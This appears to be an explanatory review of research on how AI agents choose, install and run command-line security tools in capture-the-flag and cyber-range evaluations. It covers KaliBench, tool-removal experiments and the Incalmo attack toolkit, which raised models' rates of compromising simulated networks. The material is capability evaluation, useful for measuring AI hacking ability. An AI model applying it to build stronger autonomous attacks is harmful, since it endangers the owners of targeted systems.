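# How AI agents choose and obtain command-line tools in autonomous cyber tasks

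## How an agent comes to run a security tool

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, reads the result and takes another, until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. In offensive security, which means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to get in, agents act mostly through a command line, a text interface where the user types a program's name and reads its output. Over decades, security specialists have built many programs for this interface, such as network scanners, password crackers and disassemblers (which turn a compiled program back into readable machine instructions). An agent can run a program that is already on the machine, install or download another, or write its own. The choice affects how far the agent gets, and therefore the test scores that governments and AI companies use to judge a model's hacking ability. Saying that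 a model "chooses" a program means only that its output names that program rather than another.

### The loop

A user might give an agent a file called `mystery`, with no extension, and ask what it is. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model the request and a description of the available actions, including "run a shell command". The model replies with a request for that action and the text `file mystery`. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of OpenAI's agent platform, explains that the model only proposes a call and the platform carries it out. The harness passes the text to a machine, usually a container (an isolated environment that behaves like a small separate computer), where a program called `file` runs. The harness then adds the program's output to the conversation, and the model either answers the user or proposes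 another command.

In this exchange, `file` works out the file's format for the model. According to its manual page, *file(1)*, it first checks whether the file is empty or of some special type, then looks for a "magic number", a fixed pattern of bytes that marks a known format, and then tries to recognise text. It might report a compiled program for a 32-bit Intel processor. It might print only "data", meaning that nothing matched, and then the agent needs another program, perhaps one that displays the raw bytes. The model could instead have written a short script that compares the file's first bytes with patterns the model learned in training. That would probably work for common formats but miss rare ones that `file` has on its list.

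Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 security tasks, write the loop as three operations. At step t the model turns its memory m into a response r, which contains an action a. The harness executes the action on the environment s and gets back an observation o. Then the memory takes in what happened:

> rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)
>
> sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
>
> mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

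In the middle line, the programs installed on the machine are part of *s*, so the same command can produce a result in one environment and an error in another. The Cybench agent's memory held its initial prompt and only the last three responses and observations, so it would soon lose track of a missing program unless the model copied that fact into its running notes. Newer agents keep far more, but OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

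### Functions and programs

AI developers and security specialists use "tool" to mean different things. Developers usually mean a harness function, which is an action that the harness offers the model directly, while security specialists mean a command-line tool, which is a program that someone runs by typing its name. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for one such harness function, lists two fields for the model to fill in, one for a command to run and one for restarting the session. The model can use the command field to run any program that works from a command line on that machine. A log may therefore show a hundred calls to one function when the agent ran thirty different programs.

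The model's prompt normally includes a schema, a formal description of inputs, for each harness function but not for programs in a shell. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of commands for security programs, points out that schemas for hundreds of programs would take up too much of the context window. Without schemas, the model has to infer which program fits and how to write the command.

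The same capability can be given to an agent as a named function or left for it to find through a shell. In one study, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave its agents five functions: a Python interpreter, a shell, a disassembler, a decompiler (which reconstructs something like source code) and a way to submit answers. The agents could see from their prompt that a disassembler was available. With only a shell, they would have had to think of using one and know its name, and it might not have been installed.

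### From a need to a running program

Suppose `file` reports that `mystery` is an archive in an uncommon compression format. The agent first has to notice that it needs a tool to unpack the archive. It then has to choose a particular program or decide to write a script, a step called tool selection. The model can select only programs it recalls from training, finds by searching, or reads about in its prompt, so it may never consider an obscure program that would do the job in one line.

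An agent can check whether a program is installed by querying the package manager, the software that installs and tracks programs, or by trying the command. If the program is missing, the shell returns "command not found" and the agent has used one turn. The agent can then use something else or turn to tool acquisition, which means obtaining a program that is not yet on the machine, by installing a package or downloading it.

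Once a program is available, the model has to write its arguments, the words that follow the program's name. Li and colleagues distinguish optional arguments, which begin with a dash and can come in any order, from positional ones, which are bare values in a fixed order, such as an input file followed by an output file. A misspelt option can make the command fail.

The harness controls how much of a command's output the model sees. On OpenAI's platform, the model sets a cap for each command, and the platform keeps the beginning and end of longer output and marks the gap. *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, says that Inspect's built-in environments keep only the end of output that exceeds a limit, which is 10 megabytes by default. A success code does not always mean that a command worked. By default, `file` returns one even when it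 cannot find the file, and mentions the problem only in its printed text.

After that, the agent continues with the program, changes the arguments or switches to another program. A program can fail even if it suits the task. Anthropic's shell function cannot handle programs that wait for keyboard input or open a window. A program that waits for input hangs until a time limit ends it (30 seconds in Anthropic's sample code), and the model's only information is that the command did not finish. The agent could easily abandon a program that needed one more option.

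Few runs need every one of these steps. When the prompt names the useful programs, the agent has much less to choose for itself, and when the tools it needs are already installed, it doesn't have to obtain them. In both cases, a person has made part of the decision before the agent starts.

### Where a tool can come from

The easiest programs for an agent to use are those that come with the operating system. They need no network access or installation time, and most need no special permission. In a container, though, the standard system may include few programs. Canonical's *Minimal Ubuntu, on public clouds and Docker Hub* (2018) announced a 29 MB standard container image for Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The company had removed editors, documentation and other conveniences for human users, but kept the package manager. An agent on such a system has fewer programs to run and less documentation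 to consult.

With a security distribution, whoever builds the machine can install the tools in advance, so the agent doesn't have to. The best known is Kali Linux, which comes with a large collection of security tools (over 2,000 packages, according to Li and colleagues). The main drawback is disk space. gamb1t's *Kali Installation Sizes*, a page of Kali's documentation with measurements from February 2024, lists 1.5 GB for the core system without a desktop, 13 GB with the default tools and 34 GB with everything. Kali Linux's *Major Metapackage Makeover* recommends the full set for work without a network connection. However, the official container images don't include the default tools, and the user has to install them, as gamb1t notes in *Using Kali Linux Docker Images*. If a benchmark description mentions only "a Kali container", the agent may have had the full set of tools or almost none.

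A package repository is an online store of ready-built software that the package manager can search and download. Debian, the Linux distribution on which Kali is based, documents how to search package descriptions by keyword, which helps an agent that knows what a program should do but not what it is called. The package manager then downloads the program and everything it depends on. The agent needs administrator ("root") rights, disk space and a connection to the repository to do this, but evaluators often withhold the connection. *Sandbox network isolation*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes a platform that gives a task no internet access unless the task's definition specifies it. A large installation may also exceed the time limit on a single command, in which case the harness stops it before it finishes.

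Public code sites such as GitHub host programs that aren't in any package repository, including very recent ones. An agent can often run these from its own directory without administrator rights. But a network that allows access to a package repository may still block a code site. Xu and colleagues, for example, describe a proxy that enforces a list of approved destinations. A downloaded program may also fail to run if the agent's machine has different compilers, library versions or interpreters from the developer's, and the agent may then spend many turns fixing the code. Debian warns its users against mixing packages from different releases for the same reason.

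An agent that writes its own script needs an interpreter, such as Python, and somewhere to save the file. The script usually needs neither a network nor administrator rights, although some jobs, such as building raw network packets, do require them. The drawback is that the model has to generate every line and then find its own bugs. Inspect's default setup favors this approach. Unless the evaluator specifies otherwise, the agent works in a Debian container with Python and no network, so it has little beyond the basic programs and whatever it writes itself.

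### Tests and scores

Most tests of these agents are capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. A CTF hides a secret string, the flag, behind one or more weaknesses, and recovering the flag solves the task. Organisers devised the format for human contests and teaching, and it suits automated testing because a program can check the answer. Cybench took its 40 tasks from four competitions, in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). The fastest human team on each task took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours.

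A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal, such as getting into one computer and moving from there to the next. Some CTF set-ups partly resemble a cyber range. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) places the agent on a Kali machine with terminal tools and optional web search, and connects it to the target over a private network.

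Each attempt produces a result and a transcript, the full log of the model's messages, its actions and their outputs. From many results, evaluators compute a solve rate, the share of tasks or attempts that end in success. This rate depends heavily on how they count success. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which evaluators call pass@k, and every time with probability pᵏ. For p = 0.75 and k = 3, these probabilities are about 98% and 42%. The UK AI Security Institute ran nine models on 71 CTFs, with ten attempts each, and counted a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The newest models from two developers each solved 55% of the tasks.

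OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks in Cybench outright. When the evaluators broke the tasks into steps and gave partial credit, it answered 46.8% of the intermediate questions.

These numbers reflect both the model and its harness, because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an agent tests the two working together. Zhang and colleagues kept the 40 tasks and changed the interface. With a terminal that keeps its state between commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. Those changes are a gain of one task and a loss of three, counting the best of three attempts, so their sizes mean little. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a richer interface helps every model.

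*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a review of published benchmarks, claims that performance differs more between a model alone and the same model in an agent harness than between successive model generations. This is good evidence that acting and seeing results matters. It does not isolate the effect of the tools, because a harness provides the whole loop of acting and seeing results along with them.

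Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, harness and tools to bring out what a model can do. With too little elicitation, a low score may reflect a missing program. But if an expert chose the tools on the machine, a model's success may be partly due to those choices, which an attacker might or might not be able to match. Better tools also would not fix every failure. The UK AI Security Institute read its transcripts and found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, which had been counted as ordinary failures in the solve rate.

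### Kinds of evidence

In a single-command test, a model writes one command, which is compared with a known answer. This can show whether the model knows a program and can write its arguments, but not whether an agent would think of the program in the middle of a long task. Li and colleagues built such a test because a whole-task score also depends on planning, reading output and recovering from errors, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure.

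To learn whether tools cause a difference in results, researchers have to change which tools are available to the agent while keeping the model and tasks fixed. These experiments provide the most direct evidence of what contributes to a score, but each result applies only to the tools changed and the models tested.

Transcripts show what agents ran, and many now exist. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) covers six models from different developers on 240 challenges, with a $3 cap on model costs per attempt. But when a program doesn't appear in a log, the agent may have passed it over or the machine may not have had it. The model's reasons are often missing too. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, more than three quarters of one model's commentary messages were empty.

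Evaluators can test whether agents obtain tools they lack only in runs with network access or another source of new programs. In a sealed container, they can record a failed attempt to install a tool, but not what the agent would have done with it. Reports of real attacks come closest to the situation that worries evaluators, and can establish that an agent used or fetched a given kind of tool outside a test. They don't provide a solve rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed unnoticed.

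## Tests of single commands

KaliBench, a single-command test that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, scores both the choice of program and the arguments written for it. Each of its 8,504 pairs matches a plain-English request with a reference command. The pairs cover 1,642 Kali Linux programs and 23 kinds of work, from network scanning to digital forensics.

### Making the pairs

Li and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-Max, write the requests from the documentation of 2,372 programs. It wrote 10 to 13 requests per program, each with a matching command, for a total of about 27,700 pairs. Each request was supposed to have exactly one correct command, so the prompt ruled out vague words such as "quick". When the researchers checked some of the pairs, over half of the commands they inspected contained options that were misspelt or did not exist, even though the model had the documentation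 in its prompt.

They then filtered the pairs in several rounds. They used a language model to compare each command with the documentation, and generated new pairs for the 413 programs that had none left. That left about 14,500 pairs. Next, they ran every remaining command in a container with the full set of Kali tools, and discarded the 12% that produced an error about a missing program or an invalid option. They kept commands that failed for other reasons, since many requests mention made-up files and addresses.

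For the last check, Li and colleagues looked at requests that the strongest model had failed even with the documentation. An AI agent gave a first verdict on each, and the researchers reviewed the verdicts and removed another 4.9% of the pairs. In one of these, the reference answer had swapped the input and output files. This check probably raises scores slightly, because it looked for faults only where a strong model had failed. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 31% of the original pairs left, and they set aside 5,000 for testing and 3,504 for training.

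Models take the test in three settings. In the "unrestricted" setting, the model gets only the request and has to think of a program itself. In the "restricted" setting, it also gets 20 program names, the right one and 19 chosen at random. In the "hinted" setting, it gets the documentation for those programs too. The whole prompt was limited to 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and the researchers cut off any documentation that did not fit.

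### Scoring a command

KaliBench scores the parts of a command separately. Tool accuracy is 1 if the program's name matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For optional arguments, let G be the number of options in the reference answer, N the number the model wrote, and H the number of required options that it got right. Long and short forms of the same option count as equal. The score is F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model wrote was right) with recall (how much of what it needed to write it did write):

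> precision = H / N
>
> recall = H / G
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Positional arguments get an F1 score in the same way, based on how many values match. The total score is the unweighted average of the three parts. Exact correctness is 1 only if the program and all of its arguments are right.

Suppose a user wants to sort the lines of a file in reverse order, treating capital and small letters alike. The reference answer is `sort --reverse --ignore-case names.txt`, and the model writes `sort -r -i names.txt`. The program is correct and scores 1. The option `-r` is the short form of `--reverse`, so it counts as correct. But `-i`, which means "ignore case" in several other programs, makes `sort` ignore unprintable characters. The model wrote two options and matched one of the two required, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The filename is correct and scores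 1. The total score is (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.83, while exact correctness is 0. On a real machine, this command would run without an error message but might put the lines in the wrong order.

The total score can be even more lenient. The positional score ignores order, so a command that swaps its input and output files can get full marks on all three parts. The optional score checks the names of options but not their values, so a wrong port number does not lower that score. Exact correctness better indicates whether a command would do what the user wanted, although it counts some working commands as wrong.

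### Choosing a program and writing its arguments

Li and colleagues tested 24 configurations of open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and run. They range from 8 billion to 753 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The averages were:

| | Request only | 20 names given | Documentation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool accuracy | 72.0% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Optional-argument F1 | 45.1% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
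| Positional-argument F1 | 61.1% | 68.2% | 90.1% |
| Total score | 59.4% | 70.7% | 90.8% |
| Exactly correct | 22.3% | 28.3% | 73.1% |

Naming the candidate programs almost eliminated wrong choices of program but raised exact correctness by only six points. Adding the documentation raised exact correctness by another 45 points but did not improve the choice of program. The accuracy of that choice fell slightly in 11 of the 24 configurations, perhaps because the longer prompt was distracting or was missing the relevant page.

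A command can be exactly correct only if it uses the right program, so dividing exact correctness by tool accuracy gives the share of commands with the right program that also had the right arguments. That share was 31% with the request alone, 30% with the names and 77% with the documentation. Once a model had the right program, then, the names did not help it write the rest of the command. With the request alone, about 28 commands in 100 used the wrong program, while about 50 used the right program with wrong arguments, which is the main reason to call arguments the bottleneck.

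The recurring errors in the arguments look like guesses:

- mixing up the long and short forms of an option, such as `--domain` and `-d`
- writing a positional argument as an option that does not exist, such as `--client`
- inventing a long option for a program that has only short ones
- confusing singular and plural, as in `--symlink` for `--symlinks`

Each guess would be reasonable for many programs. But Kali's tools come from many developers who followed different conventions, and a model that hasn't memorised a program's options can only guess them from the usual conventions.

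Documentation can largely replace that memory. With the request alone, the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at 41.3% exactly correct, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 20.9%. With documentation, the small Qwen3 scored 80.9% and GLM-5.2 only 74.8%. Training helps as well. Li and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on their training pairs, and its exact correctness with the request alone rose from 19.7% to 32.2%, close to a model with 685 billion parameters. Most of that gain is available from a first stage of training that takes about half an hour on one processor. However, the training pairs covered 962 of the programs in the test, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at programs it had never seen. (Three versions of this trained model are also in the averages above. Without them, average exact correctness with the request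 alone would be 21.2% instead of 22.3%.)

KaliBench shows that arguments are hard for models, but its evidence that they are good at choosing programs is weaker. Many of the requests may name the correct program. Li and colleagues print five requests from pairs that they rejected, and four of them do so, as in "Run Git with the working directory set to /home/user/project". If requests like these are common in the final test, part of the 72% measures copying. The list of 20 names also makes the choice easy, since 19 of them are random and will mostly be for unrelated jobs. An agent in a real task is more likely to have to choose between several programs that all do roughly what it needs.

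Results for individual programs also deserve caution. Across all settings, the models named the right program in 98.6% of the commands for `nikto`, a web server scanner, but never got a whole command exactly right. All 72 scored commands answer the same request, which was given to 24 configurations in three settings. Since every model failed it even with the documentation available, the fault may lie in the reference answer rather than in the models' arguments.

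The artificial wording of the requests seems to matter less. In a test of eight configurations given only the request, paraphrasing raised the average total score by 0.6 points, and casual wording lowered it by about the same amount. Bad grammar and missing words lowered it by 3.2 points.

### Requests that models did not answer

Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary systems, giving them only the request. Two were models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The third was OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running the older GPT-5.5, and only its final command counted.

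| | Requests answered | Exactly correct, of those answered | Exactly correct, of all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% | 61.83% | 61.68% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 92.7% | 55.77% | 51.68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.5% | 59.89% | 44.02% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex and Claude Opus 5 all beat GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol leads, but the order of the other two depends on whether missing answers count as wrong. The last column counts them as wrong, so it is the product of the other two columns. In that column, Claude Opus 5 is eight points behind Codex. Among the requests that each system answered, Claude Opus 5 is four points ahead of Codex and two behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

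Claude Opus 5 left 1,325 requests unanswered. It would have matched Codex's overall score by getting 383 of them (29%) right. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken 883 (67%), a higher share than it got right among the requests it answered. The missing answers therefore probably explain why it ranked below Codex, but they may not explain why it ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol.

The middle column doesn't rank the systems fairly either, because each answered a different set of requests. If Claude Opus 5 tended to leave out commands for attack tools, and those commands were harder or easier than the rest, its 59.89% would be too high or too low as an estimate for the whole test. A better comparison would use only the requests that all three answered.

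Li and colleagues suggest that the providers' safety restrictions explain the gaps. This is plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute also found refusals in its CTF transcripts. But KaliBench counts blocked and missing answers together, and some may be missing for technical reasons. A refusal should count as a failure when measuring how useful a model is through its ordinary interface, but as missing data when estimating what the model could do for an attacker who had got around its safeguards.

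Arguments still caused most of the errors in these systems. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right program in 92.5% of its answers, and about two thirds of those commands were exactly correct. It scored 87.4% on optional arguments but 71.5% on positional ones. The other two proprietary systems were also weaker on positional arguments, unlike most open-weight models. Li and colleagues' finding that options are the hardest part of a command therefore doesn't hold for their strongest models.

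### One accepted answer

KaliBench has one reference answer per request, but a shell usually offers several ways to do a job. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of recognising equivalent commands on 300 pairs of ordinary shell commands that differ but do the same thing. Comparing the programs and options in the two commands, which is roughly what KaliBench does, identified 20% of the pairs. Running both commands and having GPT-4 compare the outputs identified 91%.

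KaliBench should reject a much smaller share of good answers than this suggests, because its requests are narrower and it accepts alternative names for an option. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 38% of the requests counted as wrong, and those commands would have to be run to find out how many would have done what was asked.

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, took the opposite approach by having a language model judge whether each answer was equivalent to the expected one. He wrote 200 short terminal tasks that would each take a security expert 1 to 30 seconds. A language model judge can give credit for alternative answers, but Peters notes that it can also make mistakes. KaliBench's scoring at least gives the same result every time, which matters if researchers want to use it for training.

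Reference answers can also be wrong. Westenfelder and colleagues checked all 224 entries in an earlier test of shell commands and found just over half were faulty or duplicates. KaliBench discarded a similar share of its pairs in the first round of checks alone, so such tests need careful checking before anyone relies on their scores.

A study of ordinary shell commands appears to contradict KaliBench's main result. Westenfelder and colleagues examined the probabilities that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave to each part of the correct command. The program's name was on average thousands of times less likely than what followed it, so they concluded that the model had trouble choosing the program. Once it had the right one, the arguments were usually correct.

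Part of the difference probably arises because ordinary programs such as `find` appear in many tutorials, so models learn their options well. Several ordinary programs can also often do the same job. But the evidence from the probabilities is also weak, because models often put formatting or an explanation before a command, which alone would make the program's name an unlikely first word. Forcing Llama 3.1 to begin with the name of a program raised its accuracy from 46% to 51%, and simply removing the formatting around its answers raised it to 53%. Much of the problem seems to have been that the model did not start with a command.

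### One turn

A model taking KaliBench cannot look anything up or try again, while an agent in a real task can usually do both. The scores of models given only the request are therefore closer to how often an agent's first attempt would work than to how often it would eventually get the command right. An agent that reads a program's help page first should do about as well as models did with the documentation, though it would use an extra turn. It might do better, since it would need only one page instead of a prompt containing pages for 20 programs.

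This works only if the agent opens the right page. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on ordinary shell tasks, with three turns per attempt, and showed them the output of their commands after each turn. In one version, a search system added two manual pages to the prompt, but it found a relevant page in only 23% of cases. Relevant pages improved performance by 3.6%, and irrelevant ones reduced it by 6.4%. Even when the researchers used the reference answers to pick the right pages, the average success rate was 62%, compared with 60% or 61% (depending on the prompt) with no pages.

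That benefit is tiny compared with the 45 points in KaliBench. The models in this study probably knew the common programs already, and they could learn from error messages. Documentation should help most with obscure programs, of which Kali has many. An agent that reads a program's built-in help text also avoids the search problem, if it has chosen a suitable program.

An agent could use error messages to correct some of the mistakes that KaliBench counts. A program normally rejects an option that does not exist, and Li and colleagues relied on this to filter their own reference answers. The agent gets no such warning when it uses a real option with the wrong value or the wrong meaning, like `-i` in the `sort` example. If the output looks plausible, it may carry on with a bad result. KaliBench's exact score treats both kinds of mistake the same, although those that produce no error message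 are likely to do more damage in a long task.

*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of research on command-line agents, includes an experiment that gives a rough idea of how often agents issue malformed commands over whole runs. It tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one harness on 995 tasks from four benchmarks, most of them about general programming and system administration. The share of commands that failed with a recognisable error, such as bad syntax, a missing program or an invalid argument, rounded to 0.0% on every benchmark. The agent made helpful use of usable feedback in 76% to 82% of cases, but completed 24% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark.

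These figures suggest that malformed commands rarely explain why an agent fails, though the detection rules may have missed many errors, since 0.0% means fewer than one command in 2,000. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also judged its own use of feedback. The tasks mostly involve familiar programs, and an agent using obscure security tools would probably write more invalid commands, though it would also have chances to fix them that KaliBench doesn't allow. Longer runs are needed to measure how much a full Kali environment helps on whole tasks, and how often an agent knows the right method but fails to carry it out.

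## Experiments that change the tools an agent is given

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from seven developers on 200 CTF tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of challenges from past competitions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 42.5% of the tasks on an Ubuntu system and 52.0% on a well-equipped Kali system. This 9.5-point gain was larger than the seven-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro on Kali and the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, which solved 59%.

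### What the Kali system added

The Kali system had over 100 security tools, documentation for them, and extra agents that looked for suitable tools during a run. Merves and colleagues used a factorial design, testing the two systems in combination with several prompting aids, which separates the effect of the system from the effect of the aids. The 9.5 points are the combined effect of the Kali system's tools, documentation and extra agents, because the design doesn't separate these from each other.

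The Kali programs, the documentation or the tool-discovery agents could each account for most of the effect. The model might have needed a program that was missing on Ubuntu. The documentation might have helped it write arguments, which Li and colleagues found to be the main source of errors when models have no documentation. Or a discovery agent might have pointed out a program that the model would not have considered. Running the Kali system without the documentation and the discovery agents would show how much the programs contribute alone.

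The Ubuntu system probably already had software useful for CTFs. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) lists the software in the benchmark's original Ubuntu container, which included a disassembler, a large mathematics system, a program for opening network connections and a Python library for attacking compiled programs. If Merves and colleagues' Ubuntu system was similar, the comparison measures what Kali adds to a machine already prepared for CTFs, and the gain over a minimal system could be larger. The original list has no network scanner, web scanner or password cracker. If missing programs explain the gain, it should be larger in web tasks than in cryptography, where the mathematics system already provided much of what was needed.

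Two prompting aids, auto-prompting and tips for each category of task, often lowered performance in well-equipped environments such as Kali. In auto-prompting, a separate agent examines the challenge and writes the opening prompt for the others. Merves and colleagues describe the returns to prompting in these environments as "diminishing or negative", which implies that the aids were more useful on the sparser Ubuntu system. A tip may steer a model toward one method when a better one is available on the machine, though the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

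### Nineteen tasks

The gain of 9.5 points is 19 tasks, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 85 of the 200 on Ubuntu and 104 on Kali. A simple way to judge the uncertainty is to treat the two runs as independent samples:

> standard error = √(0.425 × 0.575 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.050

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, runs from −0.2 to 19.2 points, so on this calculation the Kali system might have made no difference.

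But the runs used the same tasks, and a task that is easy on one system will usually be easy on the other. A paired test takes advantage of this by looking only at the tasks whose outcome changed. Let b be the number of tasks that the model solved only on Kali and c the number that it solved only on Ubuntu. The gain is (b − c) / 200, and its standard error is:

> standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / 200) / 200

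The totals fix b − c at 19 but leave b + c open. The fewer tasks changed in both directions, the narrower the interval:

| Solved only on Ubuntu (c) | Solved only on Kali (b) | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 5.4 to 13.6 points |
| 10 | 29 | 3.5 to 15.5 points |
| 20 | 39 | 2.1 to 16.9 points |
| 30 | 49 | 0.9 to 18.1 points |
| 41 | 60 | −0.3 to 19.3 points |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if success on one system were unrelated to success on the other, which is unlikely for CTF tasks. The interval excludes zero as long as the model failed no more than 38 tasks on Kali that it solved on the other system. The gain is therefore probably real, but it could easily be 3 points or 15.

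Some tasks would have different outcomes from one run to the next even if nobody changed the system, because models answer with some randomness. In a government testing exercise described below, two models made ten attempts at each of 79 tasks under fixed conditions, and about half of the tasks had both successes and failures. Two single runs will therefore disagree on a fair number of tasks through randomness alone. Running each system several times on each task would remove much of that noise.

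### Removing a function but leaving the program

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed tools from agents. The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models, labelled Model E and Model F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and on the 79 tasks of Intercode, an easier set. Each agent normally had harness functions for running shell commands and a separate function for running Python code. The testers removed either the shell functions or the Python function and kept everything else the same.

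Bash (the usual Linux shell) and Python stayed installed, and the prompt still listed the missing function as available. The experiment therefore tests how an agent copes with a broken interface when the programs it could in principle run are unchanged.

Success rates fell slightly when a function was removed. Model E's rate fell most without the shell function, while for Model F it made little difference which function was missing. In a statistical model that covered all the variations, removing a function had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that the effect is zero, because the exercise tested just two models and Seah and colleagues warn that their intervals are wide. Success rates on Cybench also had little room to fall, since both models already succeeded in only about a tenth of their attempts or fewer.

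The effect on token use was much clearer. On Intercode, removing the Python function added 604 million tokens for Model E and 372 million for Model F, or about 760,000 and 470,000 per attempt over 790 attempts (ten for each task). Seah and colleagues report these as 13-fold and 120-fold increases, but the multiples look too high. A 120-fold increase would mean that Model F used only about 4,000 tokens per attempt before the removal. Yet Model F reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens about 4% of the time on Intercode, and even if that means 4% of failed attempts only, the average would be above 40,000. Seah and colleagues may have counted tokens differently for the two figures.

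An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have missed most of the damage, whatever the right multiple is. The limit of 2.5 million tokens let agents fumble for a long time and still finish. With a tighter limit, some of those runs would probably have failed.

The agents found other ways to run the same programs. They started Python from the shell when the Python function was missing, and wrote Python code to run shell commands when the shell functions were. They also used a text-editing function more, nearly twice as much for Model F and seven times as much for Model E. They still sometimes called the missing function, probably because the prompt mentioned it.

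Since the workaround was so simple, Seah and colleagues suggest uninstalling Python or blocking the route between the two in future tests. Their transcripts suggest that real shortages were also common. An automated scan of the Intercode runs flagged failed internet access in almost all of about 40 hard tasks, and missing programs about as often. These shortages occurred whether or not the function was removed, so the experiment couldn't measure their effect. They conclude that a broader set of tools seems to improve performance. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because removing the function didn't cut the agents off from any program.

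### A toolkit that writes the commands

In both of these experiments, the model still had to write every command. Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, writes the commands for it. The toolkit is designed for attacks on whole networks, like those in a cyber range.

With Incalmo, the model writes short Python functions that call five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another computer, gain higher privileges, search a computer for useful information, and copy data out. Ordinary code, without a language model, turns each task into commands. To scan, it runs standard scanners, and to move to another computer, it checks which known weaknesses the target has and searches a library for a matching ready-made attack. Incalmo also keeps a record of the computers found so far, uses it to suggest paths to a target, and maintains the connections to computers the agent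 has taken over.

An agent using Incalmo selects almost no command-line tools itself. It decides where to scan, but the toolkit predefines the scanner and its arguments.

In the first results, which Anthropic published with Carnegie Mellon's security institute, six models attacked ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Without the toolkit, no model completed an attack on any network, and the only partial success was one file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied. With the toolkit, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. One network imitated the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers got in through web servers and took personal data from 48 databases. All six models had at least partial success on that network with the toolkit.

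Singer, Lucas and colleagues later extended the test to 40 networks in *Incalmo* (2025). They compared an agent using the toolkit with the best alternative they had found, an agent with a shell and a prompt written with the help of a security expert. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. The table shows how many of the 40 networks each agent succeeded on, at each of four levels of success. An "asset" is a key computer or data set that the attacker is supposed to reach.

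| | With Incalmo | With a shell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one trial | 37 | 3 |
| At least one asset in all five trials | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the assets, over five trials | 21 | 0 |
| All of the assets, over five trials | 9 | 0 |

A difference of 37 to 3 on the same networks is far too large to be chance. It is less clear whether the difference would carry over to other networks, because the toolkit's developers also built the test networks, the attacks relied on known weaknesses, and nobody was defending. Anthropic says that some of the tooling was built with the test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new tools. To write those tools, an attacker would need some of the skill that the toolkit replaces.

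### What the toolkit replaces

Singer and colleagues compared the agents' logs with reference solutions to find out why agents failed with only a shell. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of what the shell agent attempted was irrelevant to a successful attack. For example, it guessed passwords for a service that would not accept them. It also used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of its tasks. In one run, the output of 108 commands filled the model's context, and one of those commands had returned over 30,000 characters of file paths.

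Wrong commands were thus only part of the problem, and often the smaller part. Singer and colleagues confirmed this by building a version of Incalmo without the five high-level tasks. Models could instead call the 19 lower-level actions that the full toolkit uses, such as reading a file or using one particular attack. All ten models failed on all ten test networks with this version. Correct commands were not enough, because the models still had to combine them in the right order.

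That result probably overstates the effect of the high-level tasks a little, because the models in this version could use only the 19 actions, while an agent with a shell can run any command. The shell agent had a few partial successes on the same ten networks. Still, the difference between zero and the six to nine networks that each model compromised with the full toolkit must come mainly from the high-level tasks.

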